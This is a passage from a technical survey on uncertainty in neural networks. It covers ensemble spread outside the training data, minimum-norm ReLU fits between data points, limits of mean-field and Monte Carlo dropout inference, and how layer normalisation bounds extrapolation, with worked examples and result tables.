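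The result of Dern and colleagues is compatible with the variance formula of Kobayashi and colleagues, in which disagreement persists at infinite width, because the two assume different starting functions. Choosing the smallest output weights is equivalent to starting them at zero, so the members have no random starting function and V_a is absent. The remaining disagreement corresponds to V_c, which vanishes as width grows. Members of an ordinary deep ensemble usually start from non-zero outputs, and adding units doesn't remove the disagreement this causes, so the argument of Dern and colleagues explains only part of their spread.

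Dern and colleagues also cite evidence from trained networks. Abe and colleagues found in 2022 that ensemble variance correlated strongly with the expected improvement from a larger model, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. In Dern and colleagues' own tests on Californian house prices, ensembles of neural networks had almost the same test error as single networks with the same total number of weights.

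Under the capacity interpretation, a small expected change from added width does not mean that the network will extrapolate a curved target well, because a wider ReLU network still continues the data almost as a straight line. In the example with x² and |x|, even an infinitely wide network predicts 8.1 at x = 10 in both cases.

### Disagreement and missing knowledge

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) criticises both the definition of epistemic uncertainty and the use of ensembles to estimate it. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more data would remove, and usually measured as the mutual information between the prediction target and whatever is unknown about the world. Young constructed a case in which the definition and the measure give different answers.

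All training inputs are at X = 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit J, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the label at X = 1. Training examples at X = 0 provide no information about J, however many there are, so the mutual information at X = 1 stays at its maximum of log 2. A single observation at X = 1 reduces it to zero. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect. Like J, a function's continuation beyond the data often can't be learned from more examples in the same region. More examples between 0 and 2 would never determine the third output weight of the three-unit network, but one example at x = 3 would.

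Extra data from the training range can slightly increase the uncertainty outside it. In one test, two candidate Gaussian processes differed only outside the range from −3 to 3. As the number of observations inside that range rose from 2 to 32, the mutual information at x = 4 increased from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats.

The collapse theorem applies to ensembles of predictors trained across many datasets to output the best possible prediction for each one. If this best prediction is unique, the network can represent it, and training converges to it, then all members learn the same prediction. Their disagreement vanishes even though the uncertainty remains. In a noisy version of the example, the label at X = 1 equals J with probability 0.9. The members all learn to predict 0.5, but in an ensemble that represented the uncertainty correctly, half would predict 0.1 and half 0.9. In Young's experiment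 with eight small networks, the ensemble's estimate of the uncertainty fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats during training, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

The inflation theorem is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, because it concerns models fitted to one dataset. It covers linear models with more weights than training examples, whose starting weights have standard deviation α. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all the training inputs never changes. If P projects onto those unused directions, the variance of the predictions is

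α²|Px|².

An exact Bayesian calculation with a prior standard deviation of τ for each weight gives a variance of τ²|Px|². The ensemble's standard deviation is therefore α/τ times the Bayesian one, and this ratio can be any positive number. With 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the ensemble's measured variances matched the formula α²|Px|² with a median error of 1.9%. Multiplying x by t multiplies the spread by t, so the spread again grows linearly, at a rate determined by the starting scale.

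The third output weight of the three-unit network behaves the same way. Without weight decay, it keeps its starting value, so the members' slopes beyond x = 2 differ exactly as much as those starting values do.

One reply from researchers who use ensembles is that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data from somewhere. Young agrees that this position is coherent but objects that common practice assumes otherwise, for example when a system responds to high uncertainty by collecting more data of the same kind. This dispute is mostly about terms and does not settle whether the spread is useful.

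A stronger reply is that the starting weights can serve as a prior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer showed in 2018 that ensemble members can become samples from a Bayesian posterior if their starting weights are drawn from the prior and a penalty keeps each member close to its own starting weights. In Young's linear model, setting α = τ makes the variances exactly equal. Young acknowledges this and directs the criticism at ensembles trained without such anchoring. The reply succeeds, but the ensemble's error bars far from the data then depend, like those of a Bayesian ReLU network, on a prior that can't be checked against the data.

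Some users only need to rank inputs by uncertainty. In the inflation theorem, the ensemble's uncertainty is off by the same factor for every input, so even a badly scaled ensemble ranks them correctly. A correct ranking is enough for raising an alarm or choosing the next experiment, but not for stating how wrong a prediction may be. The factor could be estimated from examples outside the covered directions, but such examples are missing in extrapolation.

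### Attempts to widen the spread

Several methods make ensemble members differ more away from the data. One of them rewards large weights, the opposite of weight decay. de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, train each network to minimise

L(θ) − λ · (average of ln θ_k² over all weights).

Here L is the training loss. The switch λ is 1 while L is at or below a chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise, so the weights grow only as long as the network still fits the data. Growth costs least where the data hardly use a weight. For a linear model, de Mathelin and colleagues derived the variance of weight k as

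max(B/s_k² − θ_k*², 0),

where s_k² is the average square of feature k in the training data, θ_k* is the best-fitting weight and B is a constant that grows with the threshold. A feature with a hundredth of the average square can thus receive about a hundred times the weight variance. If a new input has an unusually large value for that feature, the predictions differ widely. The extension to ReLU networks makes similar assumptions at every layer. It predicts a large spread when an input strongly activates a hidden unit that the training data barely activate.

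They tested the method on counting vehicles in traffic-camera images, using ensembles of five ReLU networks on features from a pretrained image model. The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when errors are large compared with the predicted uncertainty.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble | Anti-regularised ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Other cameras | 6.04 | 3.64 |
| A bus blocking the view | 3.66 | 2.99 |
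| Water drops on the lens | 2.25 | 2.33 |

The score improved clearly on two of the three shifts. It became slightly worse on familiar images in all three experiments, for example from 1.03 to 1.18 in the camera test.

Applying the method directly to classifiers failed. Larger weights produced larger logits, which softmax turned into greater confidence. De Mathelin and colleagues therefore removed the softmax and trained on squared error. For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits rose from 0.627 to 0.974. An ordinary ensemble trained on squared error reached 0.930, so most of the gain came from the change of loss. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting images from the similar CIFAR-100 dataset fell from 0.864 to 0.827.

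Another approach gives each member a different activation function. Stoyanova, Ghandi and Tavakol (2023), in *Toward Robust Uncertainty Estimation with Random Activation Functions*, chose from seven functions, none of which is ReLU. Some, such as tanh, flatten out at both ends, so the network's output approaches a constant far from the data. Others, such as GELU, make the output approach a sloping line. Because the ensemble contains both kinds, its members disagree more than members whose outputs all have similar slopes. The spread still grows at most linearly, because none of the seven functions grows faster than that.

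Stoyanova and colleagues tested five-member ensembles on 25 regression datasets. On noisy samples of x sin x with a gap between two clusters of training points, ordinary ensembles had narrow uncertainty bands in the gap. An anchored ensemble with a single activation function had a negative log-likelihood of 38.75, and varying the activation function reduced this to 2.21. The gain came from wider bands, since the root mean squared error of the predictions rose from 3.15 to 3.80.

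The varied ensemble had the best likelihood score on 13 of the 25 datasets, but wider bands are not always better. On data from a naval propulsion plant, the ordinary ensemble had a better score (−2.27 compared with 1.91, where lower is better) and a much smaller error (0.02 compared with 3.45).

Both methods increase the differences between the members' slopes or change which members have slopes at all. In the worked example, slopes of 0, 0.5 and 1 would give a spread of 10 at t = 20, half the error instead of a tenth. At t = 200 the error would be twenty times the spread.

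### Four methods outside the training interval

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, compared an ensemble with three other methods on a regression task with one input. The training data covered a limited interval, and the test points extended beyond it on both sides. The methods arrive at their error bars in different ways:

- A Gaussian process uses its kernel, which the modeller chooses.
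- Conformal prediction measures a network's errors on held-out examples and sets the width of the intervals accordingly. Its guarantee requires test points that come from the same distribution as those examples.
- A Bayesian neural network draws its weights from an approximate posterior, here one that treats the weights as independent.
- A repulsive ensemble adds a penalty during training that pushes the members' functions apart.

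Inside the training interval, all four methods had similar error bars, and their uncertainty intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. When Haußmann and colleagues included the points outside the training interval, every method's actual coverage clearly differed from its stated coverage. The errors divided by the stated uncertainty were also more spread out than a standard normal distribution.

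The conformal guarantee doesn't cover points outside the interval, because they violate its main assumption. In the simplest version of the method, the margin is the same everywhere, so the prediction intervals don't widen with distance from the data. The repulsive ensemble can produce more varied continuations than an ordinary one, but its penalty contains no information about which continuation is right. Haußmann and colleagues note that a Gaussian process with a carefully chosen kernel can do better close to the data. That improvement comes from what the modeller already knows about the function.

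## Between the data points: the shape of the fit and its uncertainty

A piecewise-linear network does not have to join neighbouring training points with straight lines. Its kinks can fall anywhere, so it can dip, rise or zigzag inside a gap and still fit every example. The function should be more restricted inside a gap than beyond the data, because a gap has training points at both ends. How much these points restrict it depends on what training minimises besides the error.

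### What a small weight penalty adds

Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, studied networks with one input, one hidden layer and an added straight-line term ax + c. Weight decay adds a multiple of ½Σ(v_i² + w_i²) to the training loss, where w_i and v_i are the input and output weights of unit i. The biases and the straight-line term are not penalized. In the limit Hanin studied, where the multiplier approaches zero, the network fits the data exactly and has the smallest value of this sum among all exact fits.

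This penalty on the weights amounts to a penalty on the shape of the function. At its kink, unit i changes the slope of f by |v_i w_i|. Because (|v_i| − |w_i|)² can't be negative, ½(v_i² + w_i²) is at least |v_i w_i|, with equality when |v_i| = |w_i|. Rescaling a unit's input and output weights, as described earlier, can always make them equal in size without changing f. The smallest possible penalty for representing a given function therefore equals its total change of slope, which is the sum of the sizes of its kinks.

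Hanin used this equivalence, which earlier work had established, to describe all of the cheapest fits:

1. Join neighbouring points with straight lines, and note at each interior point whether the slope rises or falls.
2. Before the second point and after the second-to-last point, f follows these lines and their extensions.
3. If the slope rises at one end of a gap and falls at the other, f is straight in that gap. It is also straight on both sides of any point where the slope doesn't change.
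4. Across a run of points where the slope rises at every one, f can be any convex piecewise linear function through the points that stays on or above the extensions of the lines entering and leaving the run. Where the slope falls at every point, f is concave and the bounds are reversed.

For the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the joining lines have slopes 0, 1 and 2. The slope rises at both interior points, so the fit can vary only between x = 1 and x = 2. It is 0 for x ≤ 1 and 2x − 3 for x ≥ 2. At x = 1.5, every value from 0 to 0.5 gives the same minimum penalty. The table shows the lowest-penalty fit for several values at x = 1.5, with the slopes before 1, from 1 to 1.5, from 1.5 to 2 and after 2.

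| f(1.5) | Slopes | Total change of slope |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0, −0.2, 2.2, 2 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0, 1.2, 0.8, 2 | 2.8 |

The slope of any exact fit must average 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two, so the total change in slope is at least 2. If the slope varied between 0 and 1, it would be negative somewhere in that interval, and rising from that value to 2 would bring the total change above 2. A fit with a total change of exactly 2 must therefore have a constant slope of 0 between 0 and 1 and, by the same reasoning, a constant slope of 2 between 2 and 3.

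In all of these fits, the last kink lies at or before the second-to-last training input, so the straight line that continues beyond the data begins within their range. This is a stronger form of the immediate linearity that Xu and colleagues observed.

Minimum-norm fits can differ between data points, but this adds little error when the gaps are small. None of these fits is steeper than the steepest line joining neighboring data points. If the slope of the target never exceeds L, and the m training inputs lie at 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, Hanin proved that every minimum-norm fit stays within 2L/m of the target between 0 and 1. With L = 3 and 100 inputs, the error is at most 0.06. Without further knowledge of the target, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The bound assumes noiseless labels, and Hanin left open whether gradient descent with shrinking weight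 decay reaches a minimum-norm fit.

### Which of the cheapest fits training reaches

In *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024) trained three networks from different random starting weights to fit the same five points with the smallest sum of squared weights. All three reached the same total change of slope, but they differed between the points. Members of an ensemble could disagree inside a gap for the same reason.

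Small changes to the objective remove this ambiguity, though different changes can favour different fits. One is to penalise the biases as well as the weights. In *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, Boursier and Flammarion (2023) proved that the penalty for a kink at position x is then √(1 + x²) times its change of slope, and that the fit with the smallest total penalty is unique. In the four-point example, joining the points with straight lines requires kinks of size 1 at x = 1 and x = 2, for a total penalty of √2 + √5 = 3.65. A single kink of size 2 at x = 1.5 has a smaller penalty, 2√3.25 = 3.61, so f(1.5) is 0. Boursier and Flammarion argue that penalising the biases also describes training without an explicit penalty on them, since gradient descent updates biases and weights in the same way.

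Another option is to raise each change of slope to a power p below 1 before adding them up. With p = ½, the penalty is √2 ≈ 1.41 for the single kink and 2 for the straight lines, so the single kink again has the lower penalty. In *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) proved that minimizing such a penalty leaves at most N − 2 kinks for N points. When p is small enough, the fit has the fewest kinks possible.

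Adding a second output usually makes the minimum-penalty fit unique. The two outputs share the hidden units, and the penalty for a kink is the length of the vector containing both outputs' changes in slope. Nakhleh and colleagues proved that the minimum-penalty fit is then ambiguous only if the vectors at two neighbouring points are non-zero and point in the same direction. Suppose the second output has the labels 0, 1, 0 and 1 at the four inputs. The vectors at x = 1 and x = 2 are (1, −2) and (1, 2), which point in different directions. Joining the data points with straight lines gives a total penalty of 2√5 ≈ 4.47. Moving the first output's bend to x = 1.5 would require three kinks of length 2, for a total penalty of 6. The unique minimum-penalty fit therefore has f(1.5) = 0.5. With labels drawn from a continuous distribution, two or more outputs give straight lines with probability 1,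 even if the tasks are unrelated.

All of these objectives give slope 2 beyond x = 3. In this example, the extrapolation is more stable than the interpolation.

### Smoother fits in the kernel regime

Without a weight penalty, the scale of the starting weights affects the shape of the fit. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) tracks single units with input weight a, bias b and output weight c. With infinitesimal training steps, c² − a² − b² stays constant. This is because increasing c slightly changes the function in the same way as increasing a and b by the same proportion, so c² and a² + b² change at the same rate.

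If c starts out much larger than a and b, the kink moves easily. Kinks then gather at some of the training inputs, as described earlier, and the fit is nearly straight between points. If a and b start out much larger, training mostly changes c, as in the kernel regime.

When only the output weights change and they start near zero, training picks the smallest ones that fit the data, as in the random-feature models described earlier. For a very wide network, Williams and colleagues proved that the resulting fit minimises

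∫ f″(x)² / ν(x) dx,

where ν(x) measures how densely the starting weights place kinks near x. Squaring makes sharp bends expensive. Splitting a kink of size 2 into ten kinks of size 0.2 leaves the total change of slope at 2 but reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 0.4. If the starting weights and biases are independent and uniformly distributed, the result is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. Gaussian starting weights give a different smooth curve.

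The natural cubic spline through the four points has f(1.5) = 0.35. It is straight outside the data, with slope −0.2 on the left and 2.2 on the right, so its total change of slope is 2.4 instead of the minimum of 2. The training regime therefore affects the extrapolation as well as the fit between the points.

Networks can also fall between the two regimes. In an experiment in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, networks with a moderate starting scale fit nearly straight lines between points, those with a larger scale approached the natural cubic spline, and those with a very small scale underfitted the data. Jin and Montúfar showed that when the starting function is not zero, the curvature penalty applies to the difference between the trained function and the starting function. Bumps in the random starting function between data points can therefore survive training.

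### More than one input

No equally simple recipe exists for several inputs, but the ambiguity remains. Nakhleh and colleagues placed eight points at the corners of two concentric squares, labelled 1 on the inner square and 0 on the outer one. They found three clearly different surfaces that fit the points with the smallest possible penalty. When they added 100 outputs with random labels, repeated training runs gave nearly identical surfaces.

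In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, Li, Shi and Zhou (2026) proved how fast the ambiguity shrinks as data accumulate, for inputs in a ball of any dimension. Let h be the largest distance from any point of the ball to its nearest training input. If a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, possibly infinitely wide, can represent the target with finite weights, the average error of every minimum-norm fit is at most a constant times h^(3/4). Unlike ordinary weight decay, their norm penalises units less if they are active only near the edge of the ball. They also constructed targets whose error shrinks no faster than h^(3/4), provided the training inputs keep some distance from the edge.

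Halving h lowers this bound by about 40%, but in ten dimensions it takes roughly 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many training inputs. The rate also holds for fits whose norm is within a fixed multiple of the target's norm, so training need not find the exact minimum. At least one minimum-norm fit has no more units than there are data points.

### Two approximations to a Bayesian network

The four points allow f(1.5) to vary over a range of 0.5, so a good uncertainty estimate should be larger there than at x = 1 or x = 2. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) named this increase "in-between uncertainty" in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. Two popular approximations to Bayesian inference have trouble producing it.

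Variational inference replaces the posterior distribution over the weights with the closest member of a simpler family. In the mean-field version, every weight is an independent Gaussian with its own mean and variance. Training adjusts the means and variances to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The ELBO is the expected log-probability of the training labels minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the approximation differs from the prior. The mean-field version stores only two numbers per weight, but it can't represent correlations between weights.

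Dropout is a training technique that switches off each hidden unit with some probability. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training. The user runs the network many times on the same input and takes the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the method is appealing because it is simple, needing only standard dropout layers and repeated runs of the network.

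### Why the variance cannot rise in a gap

In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that the variance under Monte Carlo dropout is a convex function of the input for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, provided that dropout isn't applied to the inputs (Theorem 2).

To prove this, write the network as

f(x) = Σ v_i ε_i ReLU(a_i(x)) + b,

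where a_i(x) is an affine function of x, and ε_i is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Only the ε_i are random. They are independent and each has variance p(1 − p), so

Var f(x) = p(1 − p) Σ v_i² ReLU(a_i(x))².

The function ReLU(t)² is 0 for negative t and t² for positive t. Its slope, max(0, 2t), never decreases, so it is convex. It remains convex when an affine function of x takes the place of t, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is also convex. Now let r lie between two inputs y and z, so that r = λy + (1 − λ)z for some λ between 0 and 1. Convexity gives

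Var f(r) ≤ λ Var f(y) + (1 − λ) Var f(z) ≤ max(Var f(y), Var f(z)).

If the spread is 0.1 at both ends of a gap, it can't exceed 0.1 anywhere inside, however wide the gap is.

Theorem 1 covers mean-field distributions, in which the hidden weights are uncertain too. It gives a weaker bound,

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(y) + Var f(z),

and holds only on certain line segments. Either the segment from y to z passes through the origin and r is closer to the origin than both ends are, or the segment crosses a plane x_d = 0 at a right angle and r is closer to that plane than both ends are. With a spread of 0.1 at both ends, the spread at r is at most 0.14. If the inputs of the four-point example are centred at 1.5, the gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and the theorem covers all of it.

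The proof of Theorem 1 splits the variance into two parts. The part due to the output weights is convex on average, for the same reason as under dropout. The part due to the hidden weights is not convex, but because the weights are independent, it is a weighted sum of the variances of single units, each of which satisfies the bound. Both theorems depend only on the family of distributions, so a better optimiser or a different prior can't remove the limits.

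### How weights can compensate for each other

A small Bayesian model for the four points shows why independence matters. It has three fixed units with kinks at 1, 1.5 and 2. Only their output weights are uncertain, each with a prior standard deviation of 1, and the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising the first and third weights by 1 and lowering the second by 2 changes f only between x = 1 and x = 2, where there are no data. The exact posterior therefore allows large joint changes of this kind. A mean-field distribution treats the weights as independent, so it must keep each one nearly fixed to fit the data.

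| x | Spread, exact posterior | Spread, mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The mean-field spread is about a tenth of the exact one in the middle of the gap, but too large at the training input x = 3. The workshop paper by Foong and colleagues gives a similar explanation and a matching experiment. With the hidden weights of a ReLU network fixed, the spread widened between two clusters of points under an exact Bayesian treatment of the output weights, but not when those weights were treated as independent.

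### What exact inference does

Even exact Bayesian linear regression produces a convex variance, because two clusters of points determine a straight line well between them. A convex variance is therefore not always a fault, so Foong and colleagues had to check whether the exact posterior of a ReLU network widens in a gap.

One experiment compared mean-field inference and dropout with two references, using two clusters of points in a plane and a network with 50 hidden units. The references were Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method that draws weights from the posterior itself, and the Gaussian process that the Bayesian network becomes at infinite width. The two references gave almost indistinguishable results, with a much larger spread between the clusters than at them. With mean-field inference and dropout, the spread was no larger between the clusters than at them. This narrow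 uncertainty therefore came from the approximations rather than from the network or its prior.

They also trained both approximations to match a chosen variance curve with a bump in the middle, with no data to fit. Dropout produced a nearly constant variance, and the mean-field network's variance was too low in the middle and too high outside. The theorems imply that no setting of the parameters could have done much better.

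### Two hidden layers remove the limit, but training rarely benefits

Adding a second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that, on any closed and bounded set of inputs, a network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function as closely as desired, with either mean-field distributions or dropout.

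The mean-field construction makes the weights of the earlier layers almost certain and gives the second hidden layer two units. The first unit computes g, shifted so that it is never negative, and has an output weight of almost exactly 1. The second computes √h and has an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1, so this unit adds h to the variance and nothing to the mean. The theorem covers only the mean and variance at single inputs, not correlations between predictions at different inputs.

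Training usually failed to find such solutions. Foong and colleagues divided the spread of the limiting Gaussian process by that of each approximation at 300 points on a line through both clusters. Between the clusters, mean-field inference and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of about ten, while at the clusters they were somewhat underconfident. Greater depth didn't help. When they started training from a distribution that already had the right uncertainty between the clusters, maximising the ELBO removed it, so the objective is at least part of the cause.

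*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a thesis, gives a more favourable example. A mean-field network with one hidden layer of 100 units had little in-between uncertainty, but one with three such layers had a significant amount, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This is compatible with the result from Foong and colleagues because they kept the standard objective, whereas the thesis tests temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to balance the prior against the data. Depth can therefore help when combined with tuning this balance.

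Two other papers explain why maximizing the standard objective, the ELBO, leaves the approximation's flexibility unused. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) notes that many weight settings represent the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged. The exact posterior covers all of these copies, but an independent Gaussian can't. This mismatch lowers the ELBO unless the approximation returns to the prior, so maximizing the ELBO moves the approximation toward the prior. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) proves that the best mean-field predictions converge to the prior predictions as width grows. The proof requires an odd activation function, such as tanh, and doesn't extend to ReLU in general.

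Another remedy is to define the approximation over functions instead of weights. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) repeated the two-cluster test with such a method, and the method's uncertainty increased in the gap between the clusters.

### Tests on tabular data

Standard benchmarks rarely reveal the problem, because their test examples are drawn at random from the whole dataset. In their workshop paper, Foong and colleagues sorted each dataset by one feature, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. Mean-field inference did well on random splits, but on two datasets, one on energy use and one on a naval propulsion plant, it failed in the gap about as badly as a single network with fixed weights. The linearised Laplace approximation, which keeps correlations between weights, did well on the random splits and had no such failures in the gaps.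 However, the Laplace networks used tanh, because linearisation caused problems with ReLU.

Foong and colleagues then used the naval data to test active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which example to label next. The data have 14 features and 11,934 examples, and most of their variation lies along a single direction, so many examples lie roughly between others. Each model started with five random examples. In each of fifty rounds, they labeled the example with the largest predictive variance and retrained the model. The table compares the final test errors with those after random selection. A model that always predicts the average has an error near 1.

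| Method | One hidden layer, active | One hidden layer, random | Three hidden layers, active | Three hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Active learning cut the error of the Gaussian process to a third or less. With one hidden layer, it made mean-field inference about six times worse than random selection did, and dropout about three times worse. With mean-field inference, active learning kept selecting examples far from the centre of the data and selected none from entire clusters near it. Dropout's uncertainty stayed high at clusters where many examples had already been selected. With three hidden layers, dropout gained about 10% from active learning, the only clear improvement for either approximation at any depth.

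Foong and colleagues chose this dataset because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so the table doesn't show how common such failures are. With many features, few inputs lie between others in the theorems' strict sense, so the problem is most relevant to tasks with few features or with data concentrated along a few directions.

### Too uncertain at the data, too certain elsewhere

Mean-field inference can overestimate the variance of a model's predictions, although it is usually described as underestimating uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, for example, describes variational methods as concentrating around one peak of the posterior and missing the others. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in Bayesian linear regression with the same prior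 variance for every weight, the mean-field variance of the predictions, averaged over the training inputs, is never smaller than the exact variance and is usually larger.

This happens because, for a Gaussian posterior, mean-field inference sets each weight's variance to the reciprocal of the corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. Each variance therefore mixes directions that the data determine well with directions that they don't. Odgers and colleagues compared the mean-field and exact variances along the principal directions of the posterior and proved that their ratio averages exactly 1. So if the mean-field variance is too small in some directions, it must be too large in others, including the direction in which the data vary most. The four-point model is consistent with this result. Its variance, averaged over the four training inputs, is 0.0075 under mean-field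 inference and 0.0049 under the exact posterior, even though the mean-field spread is far too small in the gap.

The effect can be extreme when the data lie on a single line in a high-dimensional space. With 1,024 dimensions, mean-field predictions on that line were almost as uncertain as the prior, although the exact posterior was well concentrated. Odgers and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that the same happens in neural networks. They trained two mean-field networks on the same sine-wave data, one with layers of 16 units and one with layers of 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider uncertainty bands at the data.

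Multiplying all the variances by a single temperature can't correct both errors. In regression tests with 500 fixed basis functions, the temperature that brought predictions closest to exact inference was below 1 on familiar inputs and higher, often above 1, on unfamiliar ones. In the four-point model, the mean-field variance would have to be about 90 times larger at x = 1.5 and almost two thirds smaller at x = 3.

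## Experiments that change the architecture: normalisation, other activations and feature densities

If predictions grow with distance from the data because the outer pieces are linear, replacing the components that produce those pieces should change the growth. Of these replacements, layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed mean and standard deviation, has the most complete theory. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu et al., 2025) states that virtually all modern networks contain normalisation layers and that layer normalisation is especially popular in transformers.

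### Why one normalisation layer stops the growth

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) compares infinitely wide, fully connected networks with and without layer normalisation, after training to convergence. Its theorems concern the average prediction over random starting weights. Without layer normalisation, every such network has some finite dataset for which this average grows without limit. The paper constructs one from training inputs whose dot products are all positive, with at least one non-zero label. With a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the average stays bounded over all inputs, whatever the dataset.

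The ray lemma still applies to the layers before the normalisation, so the normalisation's inputs eventually change linearly with the distance α. Their standard deviation then grows in proportion to α, and dividing by it removes the growth. For example, normalisation turns the values t, 0 and 3 into (1.35, −1.03, −0.32) at t = 10 and (1.41, −0.71, −0.70) at t = 1,000, after which increasing t further changes almost nothing.

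The proof applies the same cancellation to the neural tangent kernel K. K(x, x) is the squared length of the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. In the gradient for weights before the normalisation, the size of the incoming values grows with |x|, but it is multiplied by a factor from the normalisation that shrinks like 1/|x|. Weights after the normalisation receive values of a fixed scale. So K(x, x) never exceeds some constant C.

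The bound on the prediction follows in three steps:

1. A kernel is a dot product of feature vectors, K(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′). The length of ψ(x) is therefore at most √C.
2. The average trained prediction K(x, X)K_train⁻¹Y equals ψ(x)·w, where w is the sum of the training inputs' feature vectors with weights K_train⁻¹Y. The squared length of w is YᵀK_train⁻¹Y.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

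|average f(x)| ≤ √(C · YᵀK_train⁻¹Y).

The right-hand side does not depend on x. Ziomek and colleagues give a different constant, N√(C max|y| / λ_min), where N is the number of examples and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K_train. It can't be right in general, because doubling every label doubles the prediction but raises this constant only by a factor of √2. Their proof takes the length of Y to be at most √(N max|y|), when it can reach √N max|y|, and assumes K_train⁻¹ stretches a vector by at most 1/√λ_min, when it can stretch one by 1/λ_min. The inequality above gives at most max|y| √(NC/λ_min), which is still finite, so the theorem's conclusion holds.

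### The spread levels off too

The earlier example with training points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) shows the effect. If the network normalises the values of its hidden layer just before the ReLU, the two lengths drop out of the kernel, leaving

K(x, x′) = sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ,

where φ is again the angle between (x, 1) and (x′, 1). C is then 2π and the bound on the average prediction is 2.45. The largest average prediction is in fact about 1.15. If the labels were 100, 0 and 100, the bound would be 245. The printed constant would be 73, although the network fits a value of 100 at two of its training points.

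The next table compares the infinitely wide networks with and without normalisation. Both start from standard normal weights, and the spread comes from their random starting functions.

| x | Plain prediction | Plain spread | Normalised prediction | Normalised spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.36 | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 80 | 38 | 1.13 | 0.38 |

In this example, normalisation divides the spread by exactly √(x² + 1), which is the factor that made it grow. The spread levels off for other datasets and deeper networks too. The variance formula for ensembles contains only the variance of the starting function and the corrections that training makes to that function, and a bounded kernel limits both.

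Stabilising the predictions therefore stops the ensemble's spread from showing how far an input is from the data. A threshold of 0.3 on the spread would still separate x = 10 from the training points, where the spread is zero, but the spread is about the same at x = 100 as at a million. The normalised ensemble can also be far more overconfident than the plain one. If the target is |x|, its error at x = 10 is 26 times its spread, compared with about half the spread for the plain ensemble.

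### What the guarantee covers

The theorem bounds an average over starting weights, so a particular network can exceed the bound. In an appendix, Ziomek and colleagues state a stronger version, with the absolute value inside the average, but their proof doesn't support it. If every label is zero, the bound is zero, yet networks with different starting weights still make non-zero predictions away from the data.

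In a finite network with fixed weights, the values of n units form a vector of length √n after normalisation, so anything the network computes from that vector alone is bounded. The proof that a ReLU classifier's confidence must approach 1 therefore no longer applies, but the bound can be too high to matter in practice. For example, if 128 normalised units feed a two-class output with a weight vector of length 1, the gap between the logits can reach √128 ≈ 11.3, which gives a confidence of 0.99999.

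No single bound covers every set of weights that fits the data, as Ziomek and colleagues show in Proposition 3.4. Their construction places very large constants next to the ordinary values, so that the constants dominate the standard deviation. In the simplest case, the layer's values are 1/ε, z, −z and −1/ε. After normalisation, a ReLU and a suitable rescaling, the output is

z / √(1 + ε²z²).

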